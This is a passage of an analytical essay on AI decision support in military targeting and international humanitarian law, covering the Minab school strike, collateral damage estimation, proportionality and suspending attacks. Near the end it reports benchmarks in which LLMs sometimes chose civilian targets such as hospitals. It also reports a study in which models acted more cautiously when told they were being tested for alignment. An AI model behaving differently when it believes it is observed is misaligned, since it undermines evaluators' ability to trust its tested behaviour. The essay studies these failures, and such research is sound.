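The time between the missiles matters legally. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* asks whether anyone reassessed the target after the first impact. It relies on an account in which the principal moved children into a prayer room and called their parents before another missile hit that room, which suggests the missiles were minutes apart. But the surviving teacher put the gap at less than a minute, and the father put it at five or ten seconds. If they are right, nobody could have learned what the first missile had hit in time to stop the next.

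| Source of the count | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, cited by the Washington Post in March | At least 175 | "Many" |
| Earlier state media toll | 168 | Not separated |
| Minab prosecutor, April | 156, including a fetus | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, updated October | At least 157, all named | 123 |

The Associated Press gives Airwars' full range as 157 to 168. Some press reports cite state media as saying that 168 children and 14 adults died, but the prosecutor treated 168 as the earlier total for children and adults together and revised it down to 156. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said that about 40 per cent of the bodies could not at first be identified. The internet shutdown also kept Human Rights Watch (2026) from speaking safely with witnesses or families. Airwars' count seems the most reliable, because its researchers matched names, ages and family relationships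 across dozens of sources.

### The unpublished inquiry

By 11 March investigators had preliminarily concluded that CENTCOM officers created the coordinates from outdated DIA data and that the DIA had coded the school as a military target. A general from outside CENTCOM then led a fuller investigation. Cohen reported for CNN in July that CENTCOM had received the findings in April and was still holding them (*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

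Commanders had also not ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts, typically from the DIA, re-examine all the imagery and intelligence. One official said this was because the Pentagon wanted a body independent of the agencies involved to investigate the strike. An independent investigation is a reasonable way to assign fault, but the need for one is a weaker reason for keeping the interviews from almost everyone, as Cohen's sources say CENTCOM did, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran.

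In October, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that officials intended to hold the findings until after the November elections. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released them.

### Competing accounts of AI's part

In March officials told Barnes and colleagues that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that ordinary human error was more likely. A week later Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, that people had missed changes in the satellite images, and that an internet search could have found the school. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that Claude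 had not drawn up target lists.

Bloomberg's September report on the unpublished inquiry gave AI a larger role. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article, summarises the findings as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) also lists old intelligence, late imagery and excessive trust in AI. Kalinin (2026), in the Ukrainian magazine *Focus*, identifies the system as Maven.

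The two accounts are compatible, because relying too much on software is a human error. People failed to correct the record, and staff may then have missed the mistake because they trusted a label simply because Maven displayed it, or assumed that Maven would flag a record that was too old. In either case, Palantir could fairly reply that it did not write the DIA's record, but its defence would be weaker if its software presented a ten-year-old classification in the same way as a new one.

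Albergotti's argument holds only for some uses of AI. Software that compares old and new images, or searches the web, might well have found the school, but software that summarises or ranks entries in a target database would have repeated the entry, as the LLM did in the invented case of Site 417.

CNN's reporting points to a different failure. Its sources said that senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date, and The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that these alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform. Two sources told Cohen that the warnings were bypassed for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war. So at least one system flagged old data. That system may not have been Maven, or the commanders who saw the alerts may not have been the staff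 who trusted the software. But a commander who dismissed an explicit warning can't blame the software for failing to show that the data was old.

Woodcock and Dorsey think it is too narrow to ask whether an AI system mistook a school for a base. In their view, AI turned bad intelligence into a strike faster and left fewer opportunities to check it, whether or not AI also created that intelligence. They defend what the military calls friction, the delays that give someone a chance to question a file or look again. They also warn that if armed forces get used to this pace, it may change what counts as a "feasible" precaution or a "reasonable" mistake.

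This is a plausible account of how such errors spread, but the public evidence doesn't show that it happened at Minab. Nobody has shown that a slower process without Maven would have caught the mistake. The authors also put the early tempo at about 5,000 targets in 96 hours, more than double CENTCOM's count, and repeat the unsupported claim that Grok generated 2,000 of them. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in 1999 followed much the same course without any such software. Barnes and colleagues recall that military planners assumed the intelligence agency had verified the site.

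*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) makes the fullest case against blaming the technology. Crootof, a law professor, points to the 2021 Kabul strike and a 2015 strike that killed at least 42 people at an Afghan medical facility. In both, operators read ambiguous information as confirming what they already believed. To address such errors, the Pentagon published a plan in 2022 and hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, but under Hegseth it scrapped the policies and eliminated the posts. Crootof blames that decision and a deeply flawed process for selecting targets.

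Crootof, Woodcock and Dorsey all accept that AI can carry bad data into more strikes and that people defer to machines. They differ mainly in emphasis, though the evidence favours Crootof on the origin of the error. But restoring the lost posts would not be enough if staff then used the software to approve more targets than the people in those posts could check. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI that only copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them.

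### Whether the United States did everything feasible

Just Security explains that the United States treats an attack as lawful if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was military. A belief based on careless checks is not reasonable, and the failure to verify the target is a separate violation of the law.

This building appears to have been easy to check. It could not move, and the strike was almost certainly planned in advance. Commercial satellite imagery showed that the school was separate from the base, and Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documented the school's online presence. When DIA data is old, intelligence officers are already expected to update it with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

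CENTCOM could answer that it had more than 1,000 places to check for the first day alone. If rechecking each took 20 minutes, the work would take about 333 hours, or a working week for eight or nine analysts. But Israel's military has said that Israel and the United States spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before the war. They also chose when to begin, so they were partly responsible for the rush. A commander under fire can cite lack of time much more convincingly than one opening a campaign on a date their own side chose.

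A second defence would be that a sound system can occasionally fail, as the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing accepted. But if CNN's sources are right, the warnings concerned potential targets across Iran, and commanders knew that this part of the system was not working. On the reported facts, the United States did not do everything feasible to verify the target. Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* reaches the same conclusion.

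It is harder to say whose knowledge counts. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that commanders should have known of the risk because analysts had flagged uncertainty about the school. This argument moves quickly from what the analysts knew to what the commanders should have known. A commander can't make reasonable use of information that nobody can find, and the analyst's note was in a tool that target developers did not use.

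This is a weak excuse for the state. The customary duty to verify binds the United States as a whole, and the analyst worked for it. Neither the treaty nor the customary rule states that everything in a government's files counts as known to it. But a government that stores a correction where its own targeting staff won't see it has failed to take a feasible precaution, whatever any individual commander knew.

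A warning that the file was years out of date was enough to give an individual commander a duty to re-examine the target, even if the commander did not know about the school. The commander could then order a new check or leave the target off the list. The same warning would prove much less in a criminal case, because it concerned the age of the intelligence and did not identify the building as a school.

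### Where a person could have stopped it

At least seven opportunities arose before launch:

1. In 2019 the analyst or a supervisor could have made sure that the correction reached the target database.
2. During the later reviews of the building, staff could have compared the record with current images and changed its classification.
3. The office that maintained no-strike lists could have added the school, if it had still had the staff to update them.
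4. Before the war, CENTCOM's target developers could have asked for recent imagery instead of accepting the DIA's coding.
5. Commanders could have insisted on target vetting, which The Decoder describes as optional. It is unclear whether they did. One former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip that step on the first day of a campaign.
6. When the alerts about old data appeared, senior commanders could have held back the affected targets until somebody had checked them. A fixed naval building could have waited a day.
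7. In the last 24 to 48 hours, according to Albergotti, reviewers would have looked over the targets again. If something had struck them as odd, they could have requested a computer vision comparison of old and new images.

A lawyer who read only the file would have seen the building described as naval and had no reason to apply the presumption that protects schools. The officer giving final approval, usually a three-star commander, would have seen the same description, but either of them could have asked when anyone had last looked at the building.

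## Limiting civilian harm and judging proportionality

The naval base at Minab was a lawful target, but American forces still had to decide how to attack it with a school next door. Missiles launched at night, for instance, would have landed when the classrooms were empty. Planners make these choices before anyone judges whether the remaining harm is excessive, and software can help much more with the choices than with the judgment. A planner choosing between two ways of hitting the same target compares the civilian harm from each, but a commander judging proportionality has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, which can't be measured in the same unit.

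### Finding a less harmful attack

Suppose a force wants to destroy a command post in a warehouse 40 metres from a block of flats. It can choose from four suitable bombs, three fuze settings, eight directions of approach and 24 hours of the day, which makes 2,304 combinations. A weapons specialist working by hand will compare a few of them, probably starting with whatever worked last time. Software can model the blast and fragments for all 2,304 and pick out those that destroy the command post with the least harm to the flats. A delayed fuze might make the bomb explode below floor level. If the aircraft approaches parallel to the flats, a bomb that falls short will land in the yard. The best hour depends on the nearby buildings, since flats are fullest at night and schools in the morning.

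The result also depends on what the software minimises. A user who compares aircraft by time to strike, distance and fuel, as in the Maven demonstrations, may never see the option that endangers the fewest people. To support the duty to take precautions in choosing means and methods, the same table needs a column for expected civilian harm. The attacker need not always choose the option with the lowest figure, because the law requires only feasible precautions and the attacker may have good reason to save its one penetrating bomb for a deeper bunker. But if the table shows that a different fuze would halve the expected civilian deaths without any military disadvantage, someone will have to explain why the force did not use it.

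Software can also help with the choice that Article 57(3) requires among objectives offering a similar advantage, but not if it ranks them only by military importance. If staff have time to review only the top fifteen entries, they will miss a safer alternative ranked twentieth. A planner would do better to start from the intended effect and ask an LLM, for example, what would stop a missile unit from receiving orders for two days. The answer might include the command post, a relay mast on a bare hill and a cable junction beside a road. If cutting the cable would interrupt orders for only six hours, it is not an alternative to an attack that would interrupt them for two days. Staff can judge which advantages are "similar" only after the commander has said what the attack is for and how long its effect must last.

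An LLM can translate warnings into local dialects, and a traffic model can estimate how long people need to leave. If 3,000 people live in a district and its roads can carry 600 of them out each hour, emptying it takes five hours. A warning two hours before an attack would leave 1,800 people inside. The model also has to account for whether phones are working, since a text message sent during a blackout warns almost nobody. The most dangerous mistake is for a planner to record the district as empty because the force has sent a warning. The casualty estimate should still count everyone who stayed.

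### Knock-on effects

The harm hardest for a planner to foresee often happens far from the explosion. Geairon, an independent legal researcher, observes in *Deciding under algorithms*, an article on the ICRC's blog, that the worst consequences of attacks on infrastructure in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan came from long disruption to connected services. Water pumps and hospitals fail when the electricity does.

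Geairon's main example is an electrical substation that serves both military equipment and the civilian grid. Without a model of the grid, the length and extent of a blackout remain vague, and the commander has wide latitude to say what was foreseeable. With a model, staff can estimate how long the power will be off, which districts will lose it and how the water supply will be affected. Engineers already use such models to manage civilian networks and prepare for disasters. If repairs would take ten days and the local hospital has fuel for three, the estimate should include a hospital without power for a week. The model might also show that cutting only the line to a radar site would avoid the blackout.

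Older methods list protected places one at a time. A Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015) instruction, since replaced, sets out a core no-strike list that includes water supply, medical facilities, dams and civilian schools. The only power plants on the list are nuclear. Commands could add other sites, but a planner who relied on the core list could avoid a pumping station and still bomb the substation that powers it. A model of how the two are connected would reveal this risk to the water supply.

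Geairon concludes that AI creates no new legal obligations but raises the diligence expected under existing ones. That seems right, although it gives a force a perverse incentive not to model civilian harm with AI, since harm that nobody modelled is easier to call unforeseeable. The customary duty to do everything feasible to assess the harm should prevent this, at least where the force already has a working model.

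The model depends on good data, which is harder to get in war. Geairon notes that available records often miss improvised repairs, alternative networks and the informal routes that aid workers use. Some harm is also hard to count. Damage to a school means lost lessons, but may also mean the loss of a shelter and a meeting place. The gaps in the data are probably worst in small places. Where no target list exists to guide work on the no-strike database, the 2015 instruction puts national capitals first and towns of under 20,000 people last. An unmapped clinic and an empty field appear the same in the software, so planners need a display that distinguishes "no expected harm" from "no information".

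### Harm, advantage and "excessive"

Once no feasible change would reduce the harm any further, the commander has to judge whether what remains is excessive. In symbols, an attack would be disproportionate if

H > k × A

where H is the expected civilian harm, A is the anticipated military advantage and k is the amount of harm that one unit of advantage can justify. When two plans offer the same advantage, k and A drop out, and the planner only has to ask which plan has the smaller H. This is why comparing weapons or timings is comparatively easy.

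All three terms in the proportionality test are hard to assess. Expected civilian harm (H) combines deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, which are different kinds of harm. The anticipated military advantage (A) must be "concrete and direct". Disabling a radar so that aircraft can pass safely tonight would count, while a vague hope of weakening the enemy's resolve would not. But no common scale exists for comparing the radar with a bridge, or either with a life. The treaty gives no value for k, the threshold at which harm becomes excessive relative to advantage, and armed forces have never agreed on one.

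The best evidence on how people judge proportionality comes from an experiment. *Unreliable Protection* (2020) tested whether the answers of legal and moral experts in 11 countries, military officers in two, and laypeople converged, responded to the relevant facts and resisted bias. Unlike the laypeople, the experts and officers responded well to the relevant facts. But *Unreliable Protection* found that neither the experts nor the officers reached reasonable convergence, which casts doubt on how reliably the proportionality rule protects civilians even when the parties try to follow it.

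A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, argues that such wide disagreement limits the practical guidance experts can give, and suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person deciding. This fits a rule that depends on good faith, but it doesn't help two conscientious commanders who disagree about the same strike. Some answers are still unacceptable, and hardly anyone would defend killing 200 civilians to destroy one supply truck. But a system trained on expert answers would learn an average of conflicting views, and its output could easily look more settled than those views are.

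### A collateral damage estimate, step by step

Armed forces try to calculate the harm an attack would cause, although nobody can calculate whether that harm is excessive. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) describes a five-day American course that teaches a five-level method. Students must score at least 80 per cent in both a practical and a written exam. Schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands and a NATO centre in Britain use the same material.

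The analyst works through the levels in order and can stop when one resolves the concern. The simplified example below uses the warehouse beside the flats, with invented distances and populations.

1. *Initial analysis.* The analyst draws a circle around the target, large enough for the most powerful weapon under consideration, and looks for civilian buildings inside it. If there were none, the estimate would end here. The flats are inside.
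2. *General analysis.* The analyst narrows the choice to a broad class of weapon, such as guided bombs, and looks up its "collateral effects radius", the distance within which it may cause unintended harm. The radius is 150 metres, so the flats are still inside.
3. *Weaponeering analysis.* The analyst considers a particular bomb and fuze. The radius falls to 80 metres.
4. *Refined analysis.* Changing the fuze, the angle or the aim point reduces the radius to 50 metres. Part of the block, 40 metres away, is still inside.
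5. *Casualty analysis.* The analyst estimates how many people are in that part. It has 600 square metres of floor space, with an assumed one person per 100 square metres by day and four at night. If half of those exposed would die, the estimate is 3 deaths by day and 12 at night.

The last step multiplies assumptions together, though the result looks like a count of people. The population density is for a typical block of flats, but in this one every family may be sheltering relatives from another town. Such estimates also often leave out secondary explosions, which could occur if the warehouse contains ammunition, and deaths from a later loss of power or water. The syllabus requires students to learn the method's limitations and exclusions, but the commander who receives the estimate may not have taken the course.

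AI could improve several of these inputs. The 2015 instruction asks people who nominate a site for protection to give the number of staff and their working hours "if known". An LLM could find opening times and school timetables on local websites, and computer vision could count the cars outside a building on different days. The instruction also warns that automated estimates depend on accurate locations and that some kinds of imagery are too imprecise to provide them. A better population model would not help if residential buildings were mapped in the wrong place.

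A force can check its estimates of civilian harm by comparing them with what happened. According to an argument published in Defense Daily, recalibrating the method could correct systematic underestimates, and could equally remove unfounded concerns that needlessly restrict commanders. This works only if someone counts the dead after the strike. If analysts record damage to the target but not to nearby flats, the software will keep learning from its own assumptions instead of from data on civilian harm.

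### Why an approval threshold is not the legal test

The American military has used these estimates to decide who may approve a strike. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) explains the non-combatant casualty value (NCV), the number of expected civilian deaths at which a commander had to refer a strike to a higher authority, up to the defense secretary or the president. It cites thresholds of 30 for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and, reportedly, 35 for Afghanistan in 2008.

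The NCV threshold applied only to expected civilian harm (H), while proportionality compares H with the anticipated military advantage (A). An NCV of 30 therefore did not mean that 29 deaths were lawful. A strike expected to kill 3 people could be disproportionate if it would only destroy an empty supply truck, even though a local commander had the authority to approve it. If a strike stopped a missile aimed at a city, it could be lawful even with 35 expected deaths, although it would need approval from Washington.

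American procedure also separates the two questions. Joint Staff slides list the approval process for sensitive targets and the method for estimating damage as separate instructions. Under the 2015 instruction, some sensitive targets may need approval from the defense secretary and the president no matter how much planners have reduced the harm, so the level of approval can depend on factors other than the death toll.

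Some people who worked to protect civilians still defended the threshold. Sarah Holewinski, who directed Human Rights Watch's Washington office and had earlier advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, told Defense Daily that NCVs were critical for ensuring "some conversation around civilian casualties". She saw no "forcing mechanism" for that conversation without something like them. By 2018 the Pentagon had officially dropped NCVs from its doctrine.

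Holewinski's argument is strong for strikes above the threshold that requires a superior's approval. Below it, the threshold can cut deliberation short, because staff may treat 29 civilian deaths as an allowance. Software would make this easier. If planners can filter a list of options by level of approval, they can hide every strike that needs a superior's signature, and so use a rule meant to determine who must think harder as a search filter. The force would then carry out more strikes just under the threshold without anyone having decided that those deaths were justified.

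### Four expected deaths

Even a perfect estimate leaves open which number the commander should look at. Suppose strike A will certainly kill 4 civilians. Strike B has a 90 per cent chance of killing nobody and a 10 per cent chance of killing 40. Its expected toll is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 40 = 4

so both strikes could appear on a screen as "4 expected deaths".

Suppose strike A would kill about four civilians, while strike B has a 10% chance of killing 40 and a 90% chance of killing none. A commander might reasonably treat them the same, since 100 strikes of either kind would kill about 400 people. Another might prefer B because it will probably kill no one. A third might refuse B because 40 deaths at once could wipe out an extended family or a whole class of pupils. The phrase "may be expected to cause" in the proportionality rule does not specify whether to use the average, the most likely result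 or the worst plausible one. The Galić test of what a well-informed person could have expected suggests that a serious chance of a disaster counts, but the judges gave no percentage.

The most likely result is the worst of the three numbers to use by itself. It is zero for strike B, so a force that reported only that number could carry out 100 such strikes, predict no deaths each time and kill about 400 people. After 20 strikes, the chance that at least one had killed 40 people would be 88 per cent (1 − 0.9²⁰). The choice of number also affects who approves the strike. With a threshold of 30, strike B needs only the local commander's approval if the staff report the average, but needs Washington's if they report the worst case.

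The two strikes also call for different precautions. The 10 per cent in strike B usually reflects uncertainty about a fact that someone could check, such as whether a family is meeting in the house that evening. Suppose a drone crew looks first and the force attacks only if the house seems empty. If the crew misses one occupied house in five and never mistakes an empty house for an occupied one, the chance that people are inside when the force attacks falls from 10 per cent to about 2.2 per cent (0.02 ÷ 0.92), and the expected toll falls from 4 to about 0.9. Another look would not help in strike A, because the planners already know that the 4 people are there. To reduce the toll, they need a different weapon or a different hour.

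The screen should show the range of outcomes and what causes the uncertainty, rather than just "4" in both cases. This is the most useful information the staff could give the commander. An LLM could easily write a sentence explaining it, but could just as easily omit that sentence when shortening the file.

### The case against quantification

Some lawyers think the problem goes beyond the choice of number. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that AI decision-support tools may reduce proportionality to numerical computation and sideline judgment, ethical deliberation and legal reasoning. In Dorsey's account, this problem began before AI, with casualty models, blast-radius calculations, risk matrices and NCVs, and AI adds speed and scale.

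During the Vietnam War, the American military scored hamlets on measures such as enemy presence and government control, using subjective and sometimes manipulated reports. The scores were tidy but failed to capture what was happening on the ground. A casualty estimate can mislead in a similar way. Deaths are easier to count than trauma or displacement, so the estimate leaves those out. The first figure also becomes an anchor, so a commander who has read an estimate of 12 deaths may think 9 is a good result without asking whether 9 deaths are justified.

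Taylor Woodcock, who wrote with Dorsey about the Minab strike, examines how legal reasoning changes when commanders get their facts through software. Woodcock distinguishes systems that recommend an answer from systems that supply information. A system's assessment that an attack is proportionate would be based on patterns in past data, whereas the commander has to judge the particular attack in its own circumstances and be able to give reasons. Woodcock therefore considers systems that recommend an answer unfit for judging proportionality. Even a system that only supplies information can affect the legal judgment, because choosing which facts are relevant is part of that judgment.

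The same applies to the way software presents choices. Suppose a screen offers three ways to destroy the warehouse, with 12, 7 and 4 expected deaths. The commander picks the third and believes this shows restraint. But even if every figure is accurate, the software compared only bombs, so the list omits waiting until the afternoon, hitting the relay mast and leaving the warehouse alone. The commander may not have noticed that the question has changed from "may I attack this?" to "which of these attacks is best?"

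Supporters of numerical estimates reply that commanders guessed badly before they had numbers. Words such as "light casualties" can mean 2 deaths to one officer and 20 to another, and no one can check afterwards whether the phrase was right. To produce a structured estimate, analysts have to look for nearby buildings, consider a smaller bomb and state how many people they think are inside. Others can then challenge each assumption. The experts' failure to converge in *Unreliable protection* is also a problem for anyone who would rely on unaided judgment. However, that study does not show that estimates would bring people closer together, and two officers who both expect 12 deaths can still disagree about whether that is too many.

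This reply works for estimating civilian harm (H) but not for comparing it with military advantage (A). Counting the people near a target makes the estimate less of a guess, and a commander who refused to count them because proportionality is "qualitative" would endanger civilians. A single proportionality score, however, would hide the weighting (k) that somebody chose while designing the software or selecting its training data. Dorsey accepts that AI tools can help to prevent violations, so the two sides disagree less than they appear to. They could both accept software that estimates the harm, shows its assumptions and leaves the commander to judge proportionality and give written reasons.

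### How LLMs chose targets in a simulated war

If staff ask LLMs to propose courses of action, it matters which targets the models tend to choose. Drinkall built a benchmark to measure this by adapting an earlier experiment on whether LLMs escalate crises. In each simulation, the same LLM played all six fictional countries in an air conflict lasting 14 turns. On each turn, every country chose up to three actions from a list of 30, and another LLM role, the "world model", summarised the results for the next turn. Drinkall ran 30 simulations each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, ten in each of three regions.

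Half of the options on the menu were strikes, five each on military, "dual-use" and civilian targets. Drinkall uses "dual-use" for places such as ports and power stations, where it takes careful thought to decide whether the place is a military objective. The term is not a legal category, because in law an object either is a military objective or is not. Each dual-use or civilian target had a fixed number of simulated deaths, the average of three real events from a conflict database. A bridge counted as 5 deaths, a power facility as 10, a railway station as 30, a refugee camp as 86 and a hospital as 210.

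Drinkall used four measures:

- The *civilian target rate* is the average number of strikes on civilian targets per simulation.
- The *dual-use target rate* is the same for dual-use targets.
- The *mean simulated casualty value* is the average number of simulated deaths per civilian or dual-use strike.
- The *maximum simulated casualty value* takes the deadliest such strike in each simulation and averages across simulations.

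| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any civilian strike | About 2 in 3 | About 1 in 3 | About 1 in 6 |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Every model sometimes chose civilian targets. Llama was the most likely to do so, and the gap between it and each of the other models in the first row is too large to attribute to chance. The models barely differed on dual-use targets, and the region made little difference overall. Llama's mean casualty value was 28.4, compared with 17.6 for Gemini. Across all the models, the mean rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Each target's casualty value was fixed, so the mean rose because the models moved towards deadlier kinds of target as the war went on.

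If all six countries used their three choices on all 14 turns, they took 252 actions per simulation. Picking at random from the menu would have produced 42 civilian strikes, so even Llama avoided them most of the time. Suggesting bombing a hospital once in every few exercises would still be unacceptable in a staff officer. The totals do show that the models tended to avoid civilian targets, but this tendency failed unpredictably.

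Drinkall acknowledges that making half the available actions strikes may have encouraged aggression, that the casualty values come from very few cases and that the study had no human players for comparison. The benchmark is also a weaker test of proportionality than its measures suggest. It assigns no value to military advantage, so nobody can tell whether 10 deaths at a power station were excessive. Strikes on military targets, where much incidental harm occurs, are assigned no civilian deaths. The number of deaths does not change with the weapon, the hour or a warning, so a model had no way to take precautions. The results show which kinds of target the models chose and how readily they accepted targets with higher civilian death tolls.

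### Newer tests

Newer models have superseded all three that Drinkall tested. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine others in January and February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. They wrote 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and asked each model for a course of action. Three LLMs graded the answers using checklists that three military lawyers had drawn up from the legal rules.

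Claude Opus 4.6 gave a legally compliant answer 92 per cent of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85 per cent. Three small models that can run on a laptop scored between 31 and 38.5 per cent. Compressing one of these, Llama 3.2 3B, to run with less memory cut its score from 31 to 7.5 per cent. Such low scores are a serious concern for any force that wants to use an LLM at the front without a network connection.

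Disproportionate force accounted for 38 per cent of all violations, more than any other kind. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected. The large commercial models made subtler mistakes, including misjudging proportionality when a scenario had several competing objectives. Models that identified the legal problem usually complied with the law, so the most common failure was not identifying it. A human reviewer who reads only the model's answer may miss the problem too, because the answer doesn't mention it.

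The scores deserve some caution because the three LLM judges were also among the nine models tested: GPT-5.4 Pro (ranked second), Claude Opus 4.6 (first) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (fourth). The checklists limited their discretion, but models may still give higher scores to answers that resemble their own. The proportionality checklist also had to break "excessive" down into items that an LLM could check. A high score therefore means agreement with how three lawyers broke the term down, and other experts might well have written a different list.

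Multiple-choice tests avoid the difficulty by using easier questions. One question in *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark drawn from military doctrine, describes an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians for a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attacker takes feasible precautions. A model can get this right by reciting the rule, without judging whether 15 deaths would be excessive. The benchmark presumably omits that judgment because nobody has an answer key for it.

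Models may also behave differently when told that they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The experiment varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Half of the prompts began with an extra sentence saying that this was a test of the model's alignment with human values. That sentence lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, with a drop in all 20 models.

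This happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. The weight they gave to civilian deaths did not clearly change. Starting a war is a different decision from approving a strike, and Chupilkin did not test targeting. But if the same thing happens in targeting, a model could look cautious in a test because it gives less weight to military advantage, then approve far more strikes in use without giving any less weight to civilian harm. A tester could check for this by giving a model the same target files with and without such a sentence, and varying the expected deaths, the hour and the available weapons to see which of them change its advice.

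## Cancelling or suspending an attack

Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that it would be unlawful. This duty applies between the decision to attack and the explosion. For example, a commander might approve an attack on good evidence and learn an hour later that a family has moved in next door to the target. Software that monitors a target without tiring could help a great deal, provided someone can still act on what it detects.

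### What "becomes apparent" means

The treaty does not specify to whom the problem must become apparent, or how clear it must be. During the negotiations, Brazil wanted to write "if they perceive" instead. It was told that "apparent" meant the same as "evident", and later said it understood the word as "becoming aware". Based on this history, the duty begins when somebody actually realises that the attack is unlawful. Someone who carelessly fails to notice breaches the duty to verify rather than the duty to suspend.

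The duty of constant care largely prevents a force from avoiding the duty to suspend an attack by never looking at the target again. Jensen quotes the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to the law on cyber operations by a group of experts that included Jensen. It holds that constant care requires awareness of the situation "at all times", and not only during preparation. In the manual's example, attackers have mapped a computer network and are waiting for authorisation while an operator monitors it. They must tell the commander about any material change as soon as possible. The experts' reasoning about the word "constant" would apply equally to a bombing raid.

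Attackers therefore have a duty to keep watching the target as far as practicable, but this duty comes from the rules on constant care and verification, not the rule on suspending attacks. The distinction affects who is at fault. If nobody was watching the target, a pilot who bombed it without knowing that the attack should be suspended did not breach the duty to suspend, but the planner who left nobody watching failed to take constant care.

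"Evident" also requires more than doubt. Quéguiner asks for more caution than the word requires, arguing that if a crew sees a protective emblem on its target and asks for confirmation, the attack must stay suspended unless further information shows that the target is military. That seems right, because the rules on doubt still apply after approval. It also distinguishes the treaty's two verbs, so that an attacker suspends an attack over a serious doubt and cancels it over a known mistake.

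AI creates a case that the drafters did not face. Suppose software detects ambulances at a target and puts an alert in a queue that nobody opens. On the narrow reading, nothing has become apparent, because no person is aware of the ambulances. The state has still failed to take constant care, because it collected the warning without arranging for anyone to read it. If an officer opened the alert and dismissed it, the officer may also have breached the duty to suspend, depending on how much information the alert contained.

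### Who can stop an attack, and until when

Not all states accepted that this duty binds every soldier. Switzerland at first accepted the precautions in Article 57(2) only for commanders at battalion level or above, but withdrew that reservation in 2005. The United Kingdom stated on ratification that the duty to cancel applies only to those with "the authority and the practical possibility" to do so. The requirement of practical possibility is undisputed, but the requirement of authority is more troublesome, because a force could narrow the duty by giving fewer people the power to stop an attack. It could not eliminate the duty, because a gunner of any rank who knows that a building is full of civilians and contains nothing military may not fire at it. Quéguiner draws the same conclusion from the wording, arguing that instructions issued before an attack "can never be definite".

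People who cannot stop an attack themselves may still learn of a reason to stop it. The ICTY committee's report on the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy describes an intelligence officer who came to suspect, by luck and very late, that planners had located the wrong building. The officer tried to raise the concern, but after a series of missed opportunities it never reached the senior managers who might have intervened, and the attack killed three people. The *Tallinn Manual* holds that people in this position must take "appropriate steps" with what they know. The officer apparently tried to do so, but the force also needed a way to get such doubts to someone who could act on them.

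Planned and dynamic strikes have different weak points. In a planned strike, the crew may attack a target that analysts chose hours or weeks earlier. The crew may see a new fence without knowing that the case for the attack depended on there being no fence, or nobody may be watching the target. In a dynamic strike, the crew has usually been watching the target for some minutes and may have found it themselves, so they are more likely to notice a change but have little time to ask anyone about it.

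The last chance to stop an attack depends on the weapon. Jensen points out that some attacks, such as a shot from a field cannon, cannot be cancelled once under way. A laser-guided bomb allows a little more time. Quéguiner recounts an April 1999 NATO briefing about a pilot who launched a weapon at a radar site, then noticed a church nearby and steered the weapon into the woods. Some Tomahawk cruise missiles can take around 100 minutes to reach a distant target. If such a missile is launched at 7.00 and cannot be diverted, the planner has to judge the target as it will be at 8.40, when a neighbouring school may have opened. If the missile can be given new instructions in flight, the duty to suspend continues during those 100 minutes, so someone has to keep watching the target.

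Two strikes on a railway bridge at Grdelica, in Serbia, on 12 April 1999 fall on either side of this limit. According to *Grdelica train bombing* (Giugni, 2024), an Australian training case based on the ICTY committee's account, the pilot noticed a passenger train too late to divert the first bomb. The bridge was still standing, so moments later the pilot attacked again, aiming at its other end. At least 10 people died. The duty to suspend could not have prevented the first explosion, but the pilot knew about the train by the time of the second strike. The train's presence changed the expected harm, although it did not make the bridge a civilian object, and the bridge could have been attacked later.

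Amnesty International's *NATO Intervention in Yugoslavia, "Collateral Damage" or Unlawful Killings?* notes that NATO showed the cockpit video at a press conference the next day, and that a German newspaper later reported it had played at three times real speed. NATO's spokesman explained that analysts speeded up the tapes to get through them all. Anyone who used that video to judge whether the pilot had time to react would have assumed only a third of the actual time.

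### The time budget

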